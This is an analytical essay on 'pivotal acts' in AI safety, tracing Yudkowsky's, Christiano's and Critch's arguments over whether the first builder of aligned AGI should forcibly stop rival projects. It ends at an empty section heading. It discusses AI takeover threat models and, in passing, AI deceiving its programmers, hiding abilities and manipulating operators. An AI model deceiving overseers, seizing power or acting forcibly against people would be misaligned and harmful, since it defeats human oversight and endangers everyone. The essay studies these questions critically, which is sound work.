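# Pivotal acts in AI safety and the charge that they embrace concentrated power

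## What a pivotal act is and where the idea came from

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively raises humanity's chance of a good long-term future. In the usual example, the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and mostly from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics object that such an act would give enormous power to whoever carried it out, and that even planning one does harm.

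Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its builders intend, or at least to hold goals that people can accept. The fear behind the debate is that someone will build AGI before anyone knows how to align it. A system that plans well has reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and keep people from interfering, because these help with almost any goal. If the system is also far more capable than people, they would be unable to stop it, and it might kill them.

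Yudkowsky thinks this will probably happen to anyone who builds AGI by present methods. He thinks alignment has to work on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to learn from it. His two best-known critics on pivotal acts share much of this worry but disagree with him about what to do. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who once worked at MIRI, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction unless it is very carefully aligned.

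### From Friendly AI to the exchanges of 2022

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years its members discussed building the decisive AI system themselves. They called it Friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI whose own goals would be good for humanity. An AI that acts on its goals without further instruction was later called a sovereign AI. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* treats the plan as common knowledge around 2013 on LessWrong, the forum where most of these discussions took place. It quotes a passage saying that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", as the creator. People dispute whether that amounted to a plan to take power.

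By about 2015 Yudkowsky had turned to a more modest design, the task AGI, which carries out limited jobs that its operators set. A sovereign AI needs all the right values before anyone switches it on, whereas a task AGI only has to do one job and leave the rest of the world alone, which ought to be easier to get right. The pivotal act entered the theory as an answer to the question of which job would make a task AGI worth building. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, says the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would let a system do only that one thing and so be much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve, and the entry gives Google Maps and a rock with a sum painted on it as examples of perfectly safe systems.

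Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, dates the entry to 2015 and recalls hearing people use the term only from 2020. The term spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021. In the first, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, that in the best case he expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups would have AGI. During that period, one of them would have to do something to keep groups that got AGI later from destroying the world. Ngo suggested using the AI to make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor first choice because it would need a system that wrote AI code and modelled human psychology in detail. He considered both more dangerous than engineering very small machines.

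The argument became public and heated the following spring. On 19 April 2022, Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) attacked the idea that one AGI developer should plan to shut down all the others. In early June, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, in which he listed many reasons to expect AGI to be lethal and argued again that a pivotal act was needed. On 17 June, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposed reaching the same safer state of the world through many acts by many institutions. Christiano also published a partial response to *AGI Ruin* that month. Among other disagreements, he doubted that an act by an aligned AI is the only way to keep unaligned systems from appearing.

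### The definition, and why its authors guard it

Arbital defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This time span excludes actions whose effects fade. Curing a disease matters immensely to the people who would have had it, but it does not decide whether anyone will exist in a billion years or what they will care about. For everyday use, the entry also defines pivotal acts as good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by settling a win or by making one drastically more likely.

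Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI wiping out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. Researchers found that they had no precise word for beneficial events alone, and a colleague of Yudkowsky's rewrote the entry with his agreement. An event with a comparably large bad effect is now called an existential catastrophe, and "astronomically significant event" covers both kinds. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so general statements about how hard "pivotal" events are mean something different in material written before the change.

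Arbital calls the term "guarded", meaning that its writers deliberately keep it narrow to discourage a particular kind of argument. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety, but an applicant would rather write a paper that is sure to get finished, say on self-driving lorries and unemployment. When challenged on the paper's relevance, the applicant replies that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slow growth could make countries more hostile to one another, and that hostility would make an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step may be true, but countless things affect economic growth, and the paper bears on one of the smallest. Money meant to help prevent extinction then goes to research that universities would have done anyway.

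To count as pivotal, an act must therefore have an effect that would otherwise not occur at all. Contributing to a large common pool, such as mathematics, prosperity or goodwill between nations, does not count, however real the contribution. Arbital's main illustration is an AI that can build advanced machinery but has no detailed grasp of human minds. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software, called "uploads", at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would then get about 27 years of working time per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the entry counts the upload as pivotal because it drastically changes the best strategy. Instead of racing the rest of the world, the researchers would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

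### The deck of cards

The same entry compares the future of AI to a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. The other cards are lesser AI products, such as chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace appears or another card permanently stops the deal.

If a shuffled deck has ten aces and only one is red, the chance that the first ace to appear is the red one, and so the chance of a good ending, is 10%. Adding other cards or dealing more slowly delays the first ace but doesn't change those odds. Arbital uses this point to answer people who say that companies want voice assistants rather than general AI. The assistants may well come first, but developing them doesn't remove any aces from the deck.

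Two kinds of card do matter. One is a joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing, which is astronomically significant though not necessarily good. The other changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red, and this one is pivotal even though the game goes on. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", even though that one percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation on a planet of eight billion people. The entry does not specify where the threshold lies between one and eighty percentage points.

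A weakness of the comparison is that the colours of the aces are fixed during the deal. If alignment research continues in the meantime, a slower deal turns some black aces red, and delay starts to look valuable. Raemon complains that people stretch "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter under the post replies that a delay can qualify if it is combined with something else. For example, a six-year delay is enough for someone with a second plan that will work if humanity survives those six years. A similar dispute followed the 2021 conversations, when a reader proposed nuclear strikes on every semiconductor factory. The reply was that the world would rebuild the factories within a generation and be back in the same position. The reader countered that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, having ten years instead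 would multiply the time for solving alignment by between five and twenty. Whether a delay is pivotal therefore depends on what people would do with it, which can't be determined from the definition.

### What is on the lists

Arbital's potential pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence enough that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. It also lists things that a task AGI might do: upload people and run them fast, prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, or design nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) that leads directly to one of the other items. The item people have fought over is preventing hostile superintelligences. The entry adds in parentheses that in "the nice case" the prevention is only temporary and the collateral damage acceptable, which implies that there are less nice cases.

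The non-pivotal examples are curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, making a billion dollars on the stock market, the loss of driving jobs to robotic cars, and an expensive treatment that adds five IQ points but does not work reliably on people who are already very clever. The borderline examples are a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

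Intelligence enhancement appears in all three groups, at three strengths, and illustrates the concept fairly well. Raising the average person's IQ by five points would not change who solves alignment or when. Raising everyone's IQ to at least 120 would transform society and might or might not transform alignment research. People enhanced beyond the present human maximum could plausibly do what nobody alive can. Brain uploading is listed as a potential pivotal act, but a scan detailed enough to reveal the brain's algorithms is listed as an existential catastrophe, because others might use those algorithms to build an unaligned AI modelled on the brain.

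### A test case from November 2026

One of the non-pivotal entries has since come true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, the company's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

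Arbital says, in effect, that such a proof would be good for whoever found it but would not help solve the alignment problem, and this turned out to be true. Anthropic and its rivals went on competing. On the day of the announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September. Nobody gained the means to stop a dangerous AGI project, and alignment remained unsolved.

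The best case for calling the proof pivotal rests on what it reveals about AI. Williams asks in a subtitle whether it is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced systems, and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) notes that some people wonder whether superintelligence has begun. If they are right, the proof would be excellent evidence that superintelligence is close, but it would not have changed whether superintelligence turns out well or badly. The proof might also frighten governments into acting, but then their action would be the candidate for a pivotal act, and the proof would be one of many things that led to it.

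The episode resembles a thought experiment in the same Arbital entry, about an AI so tightly confined that it can only produce machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The problem is that nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo in 2021. If a formal proof of something like the abc conjecture, another hard problem about whole numbers, would somehow save humanity, he thought a fairly shallow theorem-proving AI might be able to supply it without killing anyone. He did not believe an AI that shallow could help with alignment.

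The number theory theorem is an easy test, though, because few people would have expected it to end the danger from AI. Harder cases are changes that are each too small to qualify but might add up, since forty changes of one percentage point would also take the odds from 50% to 90%. A commenter on Raemon's post raises this objection and wants the term dropped. The commenter expects most AI safety to come about in much the way engineers make a nuclear power station safe, with many layers of defence that each stop some failures from spreading, and hardly ever with one heroic intervention. Another commenter replies that AGI destroys the world by default, that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future, and that general rules about complex systems are poor guides to an unprecedented event. The definition is neutral between these views, but the habit of looking for pivotal acts is less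 neutral because it directs attention to large single moves.

### What "burn all GPUs" means

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to burn, or in the 2021 version melt, all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which companies train and run AI models. In the version he described to Ngo, an AGI designs microscopic self-replicating machines that spread through the open air, find the GPUs and destroy them. He has added elsewhere that the machines would also have to prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, so that AGI development stopped until somebody chose to unlock it. Without that addition, the example would fail for the same reason as the strikes on chip factories.

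Yudkowsky does not propose destroying the world's GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* he calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power and machine intelligence that a real pivotal act would need. It is also needlessly hard to align, because the machines would have to work across the Earth's whole surface without damaging anything else. He says that if it were the easiest sufficient act, it would be the correct answer and he could not disown it. He has another act in mind, which he did not name to Ngo and also places outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will consider in public. With the GPU example, he can discuss the required level of power and, when somebody is outraged, truthfully reply that he has no such plan.

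Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods. He asks how a method would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Often, he says, it then becomes clear that the system in question could not do anything so powerful, or that the method would not work on a system that could. This connects with his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that would end the danger but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Critch quotes this claim and agrees with it, but draws the opposite lesson, that no single actor should attempt a pivotal act if none can do so safely.

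Readers have reasonably found the disclaimer slippery. Critch was not sure whether the passage was meant to advocate that AGI developers burn other people's GPUs, but thought it could certainly be read that way. In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky explained his wording differently, saying he had picked "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. The two explanations are compatible, because he disowns this particular act but stands by the claim that the right one would take nearly as much power. That claim is what matters for the question of concentrated power.

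### Four properties that come apart

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a pivotal act as one thing when the examples have up to four separate properties: a large effect, a single actor, the use of force, and the use of AGI. Arbital's definition requires only the large effect. Critch's April 2022 essay criticizes acts with all four, in which an AGI team uses its own safe AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. Critch did not invent this version, since *AGI Ruin* also describes the few actors with AGI using it to stop the rest. But a defense of pivotal acts in Arbital's sense is not yet a defense of the kind Critch criticizes.

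Critch uses "forcibly" to describe methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, whether or not anyone gets hurt. These include hacking, small robots that wreck hardware, threats, and AI-generated mass media campaigns that aim to close down competitors by legal means. Some people would hesitate to call such campaigns force, but the table follows Critch's usage.

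| Example | Large effect | One actor | Force | Use of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying AI chips worldwide | Yes, if nobody can rebuild | Yes, in the usual telling | Yes | Yes, in the usual telling |
| Uploading researchers | Yes | Probably | Not in the upload itself | Yes |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Only if very strong | Not necessarily | No | Not necessarily |
| A treaty against building AGI | Only if it holds everywhere | No | Against those who defy it | No |
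| World government with monitoring | Borderline | Yes, once it exists | Yes | No |

Destroying chips is the only example with all four properties, and it is also the best known. Only the first property certainly applies to strong intelligence enhancement. Several laboratories could develop it openly, and nobody would have to give anything up, so a person could hope for this pivotal act and still detest unilateral power.

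The treaty and the world government are harder to classify, because founding them differs from running them. Many states could negotiate either one by consent. But a world government would then be a single authority with the means to inspect and compel, and a treaty needs somebody to deal with the countries that refuse to sign. The same difficulty arises with an example in Critch's June essay, a worldwide network of devices, built by several states and companies, that would disable computers running rogue AI. Having many builders answers the objection about a single actor, but it does not answer the one about force. Yudkowsky asked who would operate the devices, and what violence would be used against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers.

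By contrast, uploading fifty willing researchers violates nobody's property, but the group that controls the copies gains centuries of thinking time within weeks, while everyone else has only those weeks. One defender of pivotal acts prefers this example to melting GPUs because it is less destructive, and suggests that thousands of fast-running copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Those interventions would again involve force, and the people who own the copies would decide when to use it.

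## The argument that the first builder of aligned AI must stop the others

The case for a pivotal act by the first builder of aligned AGI has six steps. Yudkowsky argues for all of them in *AGI Ruin* or in his 2021 conversations with Ngo, though not in this order:

1. Unaligned AGI kills everyone once it is powerful enough.
2. Soon after one group can build AGI, several others can too.
3. If the leading group merely holds back, the others go ahead.
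4. No AI that is weak enough to be safe can end this danger.
5. Nothing that people or governments can do without AGI will end it either.
6. So the first group with an aligned AGI must use it for one very large act that stops the others.

Points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* contain most of this argument. Yudkowsky writes that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly ...". Building something harmless isn't enough either. "A sponge is very passively safe", he writes, but owning one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the few actors with AGI have to do something "strong enough to flip the gameboard". He rules out doing this with a system weak enough to be safe, because "there are no pivotal weak acts".

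The conclusion applies only to a group that has managed to align its AGI, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will. In a comment on his first conversations with Ngo, he judged that humanity, on its current course, was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving". "Aligned" here means only that the AGI carries out a single pivotal act and leaves survivors. Yudkowsky would accept one with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

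### How the danger adds up

A hypothetical example shows why a well-behaved leader might not be enough. Suppose each project able to build AGI has a 5% chance each year of producing an unaligned one that kills everyone. One project can build AGI in the first year, three can in the second, and six can from the third year on. The 5% is invented, but the six follows Yudkowsky's guess that five more actors would catch up within two years. If the projects' chances are independent, the chance of disaster in a year with *n* projects is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

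| Year | Projects | Chance of disaster that year | Total chance so far | Total so far if the leader's project is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 26% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 6 | 26% | 68% | 58% |
| 10 | 6 | 26% | 93% | 88% |

If the leading project is harmless, the total ten-year risk falls only from 93% to 88%, because five other projects are still running. If extra care halved the yearly risk from each of those five to 2.5%, the ten-year total would still be about 65%.

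These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the number of projects never shrinks and that each project stays equally dangerous every year. A pivotal act would reduce the number of projects. Yudkowsky's critics mostly doubt that the danger per project stays constant. Suppose that better alignment methods halve every project's risk each year, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on. If the leader is harmless, the total risk over ten years is then 16%, and it never passes 17% however long the projects run.

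What the first builder should do depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. A pivotal act with a 50% chance of killing everyone would be a good bet if the risk without it were 88%, but a terrible one if that risk were 16%.

### Whether people get any warning

Christiano grants that if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he disputes the scenario in which one project fails once and nanotechnology kills everyone soon afterwards. He argues that by the time an AI can do that, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed human research. He also argues that an AI that hid its abilities while it waited for a chance to strike would lose out in training to one that displayed them, because companies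 constantly train their systems to do impressive things.

Yudkowsky answers that the worst problems may not show up in weaker systems. An AI won't behave well to fool its programmers until it is clever enough to think of doing so, and he expects about half of the serious problems to appear only after this deception does. Christiano replies that researchers can create the deceptive behaviour deliberately and study it in advance. He argues that everyone dies anyway if they fail to solve it, and that solving it lets them go on to study the problems that come after it.

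Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing useful from failures before it. This complaint seems fair. The more people can learn from small failures, the faster the danger per project falls, and the weaker the case for doing something desperate. But Christiano adds that a company could ignore the warnings and carry on, because it can probably build valuable products without solving alignment.

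### How long a lead lasts

Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years is a best case, in which people have already solved many social difficulties. He also told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and an AGI that would destroy the world if somebody increased its computing power.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to the idea that dangerous technology spreads quickly. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that thirty years after the first atomic bomb, people would be able to build their own in their back yards, and that governments would not be competent enough to prevent it. Ngo admitted that he would have had no compelling reply at the time, even though the prediction would have turned out to be wrong.

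Yudkowsky agreed that things had gone surprisingly well with nuclear weapons, but thought this depended on the properties of the bombs. Not every country can mine uranium, and centrifuges stayed hard to build. Building more powerful bombs also doesn't generate more and more wealth until, at some unmarked point, the bombs ignite the atmosphere. He said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI produced no more wealth, if AGI consisted entirely of hardware, and if the button that destroyed the world were clearly labeled.

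Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had improved efficiency 44-fold over seven years. At that rate, a result that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $23 million in seven years, even if chips got no cheaper. Yudkowsky accepted that governments in control of all the training chips could keep a bomb-like AGI locked up for that long. But he worried that someone might find a new method as important as deep learning, after which governments would have to control individual GPUs. He also thought there was a valid argument that a narrow global supply chain for chips makes control more feasible. So his short window assumes that nobody has taken control of the chips, and how fast AGI spreads is partly a political choice.

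A 2026 race to solve a mathematics problem shows, on a small scale, how quickly rivals can follow one another. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for almost a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set its own agents to work on all the open ones. They had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September. Credit is in dispute, and Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI trained its model on his drafts. Even so, a rumour was enough to start a rival effort, which reached a solution three weeks after the first breakthrough. But both companies were already at the frontier, and Yudkowsky's argument also needs the fifth and sixth groups to catch up.

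### Protecting people instead of stopping rivals

Perhaps the leader could leave its rivals alone and instead make the world harder to destroy. A reader of Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested three ways for a safe AGI to do this. It could supply defences, such as vaccines against engineered viruses. It could deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm people, which breaks fewer norms than shutting them all down in advance. And it could help rivals strike bargains and trust each other. The reader later withdrew the comment and wrote in a follow-up that the idea has a weakness, because safety takes time and money, so a less careful project might overtake the safe one.

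Christiano holds a stronger version of this view. He wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned AI could. Humanity could then expect to hold its own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. A defender of pivotal acts replied that equal ability does not help if attackers have the advantage, and that muddling along works only if all the misaligned systems "just happen" to find no way to kill everyone. Christiano answered that one could say the same of terrorists. He argued that the balance between attack and defence changes gradually, and that states respond with better protection, narrow treaties and eventually stronger institutions.

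Christiano also objects to measuring the danger in calendar years. If AIs are doing most of the thinking, the five years after AGI might contain as much thought and change as many centuries of human history. On this view, it makes little sense for people today to plan one decisive act to cover that whole period. Christiano acknowledges that this argument helps only if those AIs represent human interests reasonably well. The two sides' disagreement depends on how far AI favours attackers, but neither offers any measurement of this.

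### Why a weak AI would not do

Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts. If people could end the danger with a plan of their own, they could start today. They haven't, and the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are, so they need a system that finds plans they could not. But a system that can work out how to bring about a real-world outcome as unlikely as the end of all AGI projects is powerful enough to be dangerous if its aims are slightly off.

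He illustrated the harmless side of the dilemma with a one-line computer program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. This high-level plan is perfectly safe to produce but useless, because all the difficulty lies in working out what Ngo should do. On this view, having the AI only write plans for people to read and carry out does not remove the danger, because a plan good enough to change the course of history is about as dangerous when people carry it out as when the AI does.

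The dilemma has a gap, however, because some act might need an ability that people lack but that is still narrow enough to be safe. Chess programs, for example, outplay people without being dangerous. Yudkowsky rules this out because nobody has named such an act and he sees no reason why one should exist. That is a reasonable guess given that the search has failed so far, but it isn't a proof, and he admitted to Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little.

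### Ngo's theorem prover

Ngo spent much of the 2021 exchange trying to widen this gap. He thought people could train an AI to prove theorems far beyond human ability without the AI acquiring any goals in the outside world. Humans want power largely because their ancestors had to survive and compete, he argued, whereas a theorem prover would be trained only on theorems. He hoped to extend this approach to science, and then to alignment research, which he saw as a particularly hard science. Such an AI might solve alignment before anyone built an AI that could take over.

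Yudkowsky accepted the first part, as his remark about the abc conjecture shows: memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns and searching through them might be enough for formal proof. He objected to the move from proofs to science, and gave or accepted three reasons:

- A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific answer.
- A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist must model that world.
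- Most science also needs experiments, and designing an experiment means planning actions for the sake of their effects.

All three rest on his view that abilities come in bundles. An AI that learns to drive red cars very well will be nearly able to drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, he expected an AI that could do alignment research to be nearly able to deceive and outmanoeuvre the people it worked for.

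Ngo proposed ways to separate an AI's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. An AI trained only on tasks lasting a few hours or days might lose track of its plans after a week, and so be unable to carry out a long plot. Yudkowsky called such limits an obvious but insufficient precaution. He mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) that could then handle about 4,000. Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed nanomachines while spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal.

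Ngo remarked that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", which is partly right. Yudkowsky could object to every modest use of AI that it would not save the world. He was usually right about that, but the objection holds only if one thing has to save the world by itself.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In their later conversation, Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics with shallow methods, as it had with Go. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science, but noted that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics. Since then AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Willison, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to turn the argument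 into a proof that a computer could check.

Ngo was therefore right that AI could go beyond human mathematics without first taking over the world. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, so it does not refute him, but it gives some reason to doubt one of his worries. He told Ngo that an AGI with the intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. AI now does mathematics at a level that very few people ever reach, and it has not destroyed the world. If such ability becomes lethal at some level, that level is higher than a reader of the 2021 transcript might have guessed.

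Other features of these results fit Yudkowsky's side better. Ngo had in mind an AI that perhaps understood only mathematics, but Claude and GPT-6 Astra are general-purpose models that also write software and discuss almost anything. Ngo also hoped that agents would be forgetful, which might have made the work fail after a few hours. Even if each agent quickly lost track of what it was doing, thousands of them together kept up a search for more than three days.

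The proofs are weak evidence either way on whether AI can solve alignment. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a formal proof in Lean, which Lean could check because mathematicians had stated the question exactly. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of "this system will not turn on us". Christiano thinks that checking an answer is much easier than producing one in virtually every field, and that people could therefore judge an AI's ideas about alignment. Mathematics is the most favourable case for that view. A better test would be whether an alignment method that an AI devised and people judged sound still worked in a more capable system.

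### Many small contributions

Christiano's main objection is that a weak AI doesn't have to end the danger by itself. He lists three ways in which aligned AI can reduce the period of risk. It can speed up alignment research. It can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, which would make companies and governments more willing to slow down. And it can use up "free energy", his term for the easy opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already taken the profitable work, repaired the insecure computers and put the spare chips to use, a new rogue AI has far fewer resources to seize.

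None of these measures has to be decisive. Another contribution to the debate makes the same point in terms of speed. If a year of work on alignment and governance postpones disaster by more than a year, the deadline gets further away, even though no single piece of work prevents the disaster. Modest measures might achieve this even without help from AI.

The improvements have to reach every project. In the invented example, halving the danger each year held the total to 16%, but only because all the projects used the better methods. A single project that joined in the third year and ignored them would by itself have a 34% chance of causing disaster by the tenth. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here. He so often used Facebook's laboratory as an example because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety, and a discovery about alignment doesn't make a project safer if the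 people running it won't use it. Christiano would have to rely on the demonstrations of danger, or on governments persuaded by them, to deal with such a project.

The gradual progress that Christiano expects would also make a pivotal act much harder. If slightly weaker AIs are already in use in every industry and army, the first group with AGI has no overwhelming lead. An AI that could have melted the world's GPUs in 2021 might fail if other capable systems were defending them. People who expect a sudden jump in ability that puts one system far ahead of all the others therefore consider pivotal acts more necessary and more feasible than people who expect gradual progress do.

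### What politics can do without AGI

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested two political routes. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. The other was to give world leaders arguments or demonstrations frightening enough to make them hold AI back.

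Yudkowsky thought that countries, judging by their past behavior, would never agree to enough monitoring, and that any monitoring they did agree to would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked what the AI would add to this plan, since people could already try it without one. He objected to using an AI for persuasion because one that produced strong enough arguments would be a superhuman manipulator, and he could hardly think of a worse field for attempting alignment. This last reply seems too quick, because a demonstration that an AI can break into a power station is evidence and can persuade people without manipulating them.

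Arms control has a mixed record. When Yudkowsky mentioned that treaties on biological weapons had failed, Carl Shulman, another participant, explained that those treaties lacked verification provisions because the great powers cared little about such weapons. The nuclear and chemical agreements did provide for verification, and they worked. Shulman thought the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaties would be a statement of safety principles that everybody signed but nobody enforced, which Yudkowsky found all too plausible.

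Christiano shares much of this pessimism. He calls stopping the development of powerful AI a difficult policy problem, and countries have often failed to cooperate on such problems even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID lowered his confidence. But he compares the odds of political influence with those of a pivotal act, which works only if somebody first aligns an extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks that step will almost certainly go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives humanity a 2% chance of surviving overall. The act can't have a better chance than that, so ordinary political influence would be the better bet if its chance of working were above 2%. Christiano thinks its odds, though poor, are much higher than the overall odds of survival that Yudkowsky gives.

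Yudkowsky's position is still consistent. His overall odds already include the chance that politics succeeds, so he must think that chance is even smaller. He can also say that a political success would only buy time, and that somebody would eventually have to solve alignment. But the comparison shows how sure he has to be. Christiano says that preferring the act requires extreme confidence about the details of government. In his view, someone who knew a great deal about government might be entitled to that confidence, but Yudkowsky doesn't seem to be.

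### Whether the conclusion follows

Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people, and it had only two premises: AGI could cause extinction, and if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause extinction. He accepts both, except that he would write "the world" in place of "the group", but he denies that they imply that the first group should destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. The outsiders can then help to bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything by force at the last minute.

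Critch is right that the argument he describes has a gap, but adding the premise that nothing short of AGI will work closes most of it. The dispute is then about whether that premise is true. A commenter on his essay similarly argued that supporters of pivotal acts are far more pessimistic about convincing institutions, rather than committing a fallacy. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody knows how to make the United Nations care. Another reader thought that even most supporters would give a pivotal act a low chance of success, but regulation a lower one.

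Even taken together, the premises imply that somebody has to use AGI, but not that its developer has to act alone or in secret. A developer could offer the system to a government or a group of governments, or share the work among many institutions, as Critch recommends in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. One reader described this, in terms Critch liked, as a trade-off between technical and political ability. On this view, any realistic plan needs some of each, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Political support would be unnecessary only for somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement, and superintelligence would be unnecessary only for somebody with the whole world's support.

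His hopes for evidence also depend on what outsiders conclude from it. The Navier–Stokes proof was as surprising a demonstration as anyone could have wished for in 2022, but The Straits Times describes mathematicians divided between excitement and fear that AI would weaken human understanding of their subject. People can be amazed at what an AI does without concluding that it might kill them, so a company that wants regulation would have to show that AI is dangerous as well as capable.

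The conclusion might also hold as a forecast, because whoever first controls AGI could attempt such an act whether or not Yudkowsky's premises are true. If the first aligned AGIs follow their owners' instructions, each new owner is another person who might order an attack, so the leader has a reason to stop AGI from spreading even if alignment turns out to be easy. The forecast therefore requires much less than Yudkowsky's argument, since the people in charge only have to believe that their rivals are dangerous and that they can stop those rivals.

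The first builder might be wrong to believe that it could stop the others. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. A company with a lead of a few weeks might also decide that an attempt was too risky. Critch reported in 2022 that the leading laboratories did not endorse pivotal acts, but none of them yet had an AGI, or a rival about to get one. If the people who end up owning the AGI do conclude that they must stop the others, persuading safety researchers to give up the idea would do little to remove the temptation.

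## How much power a pivotal act would give whoever carried it out

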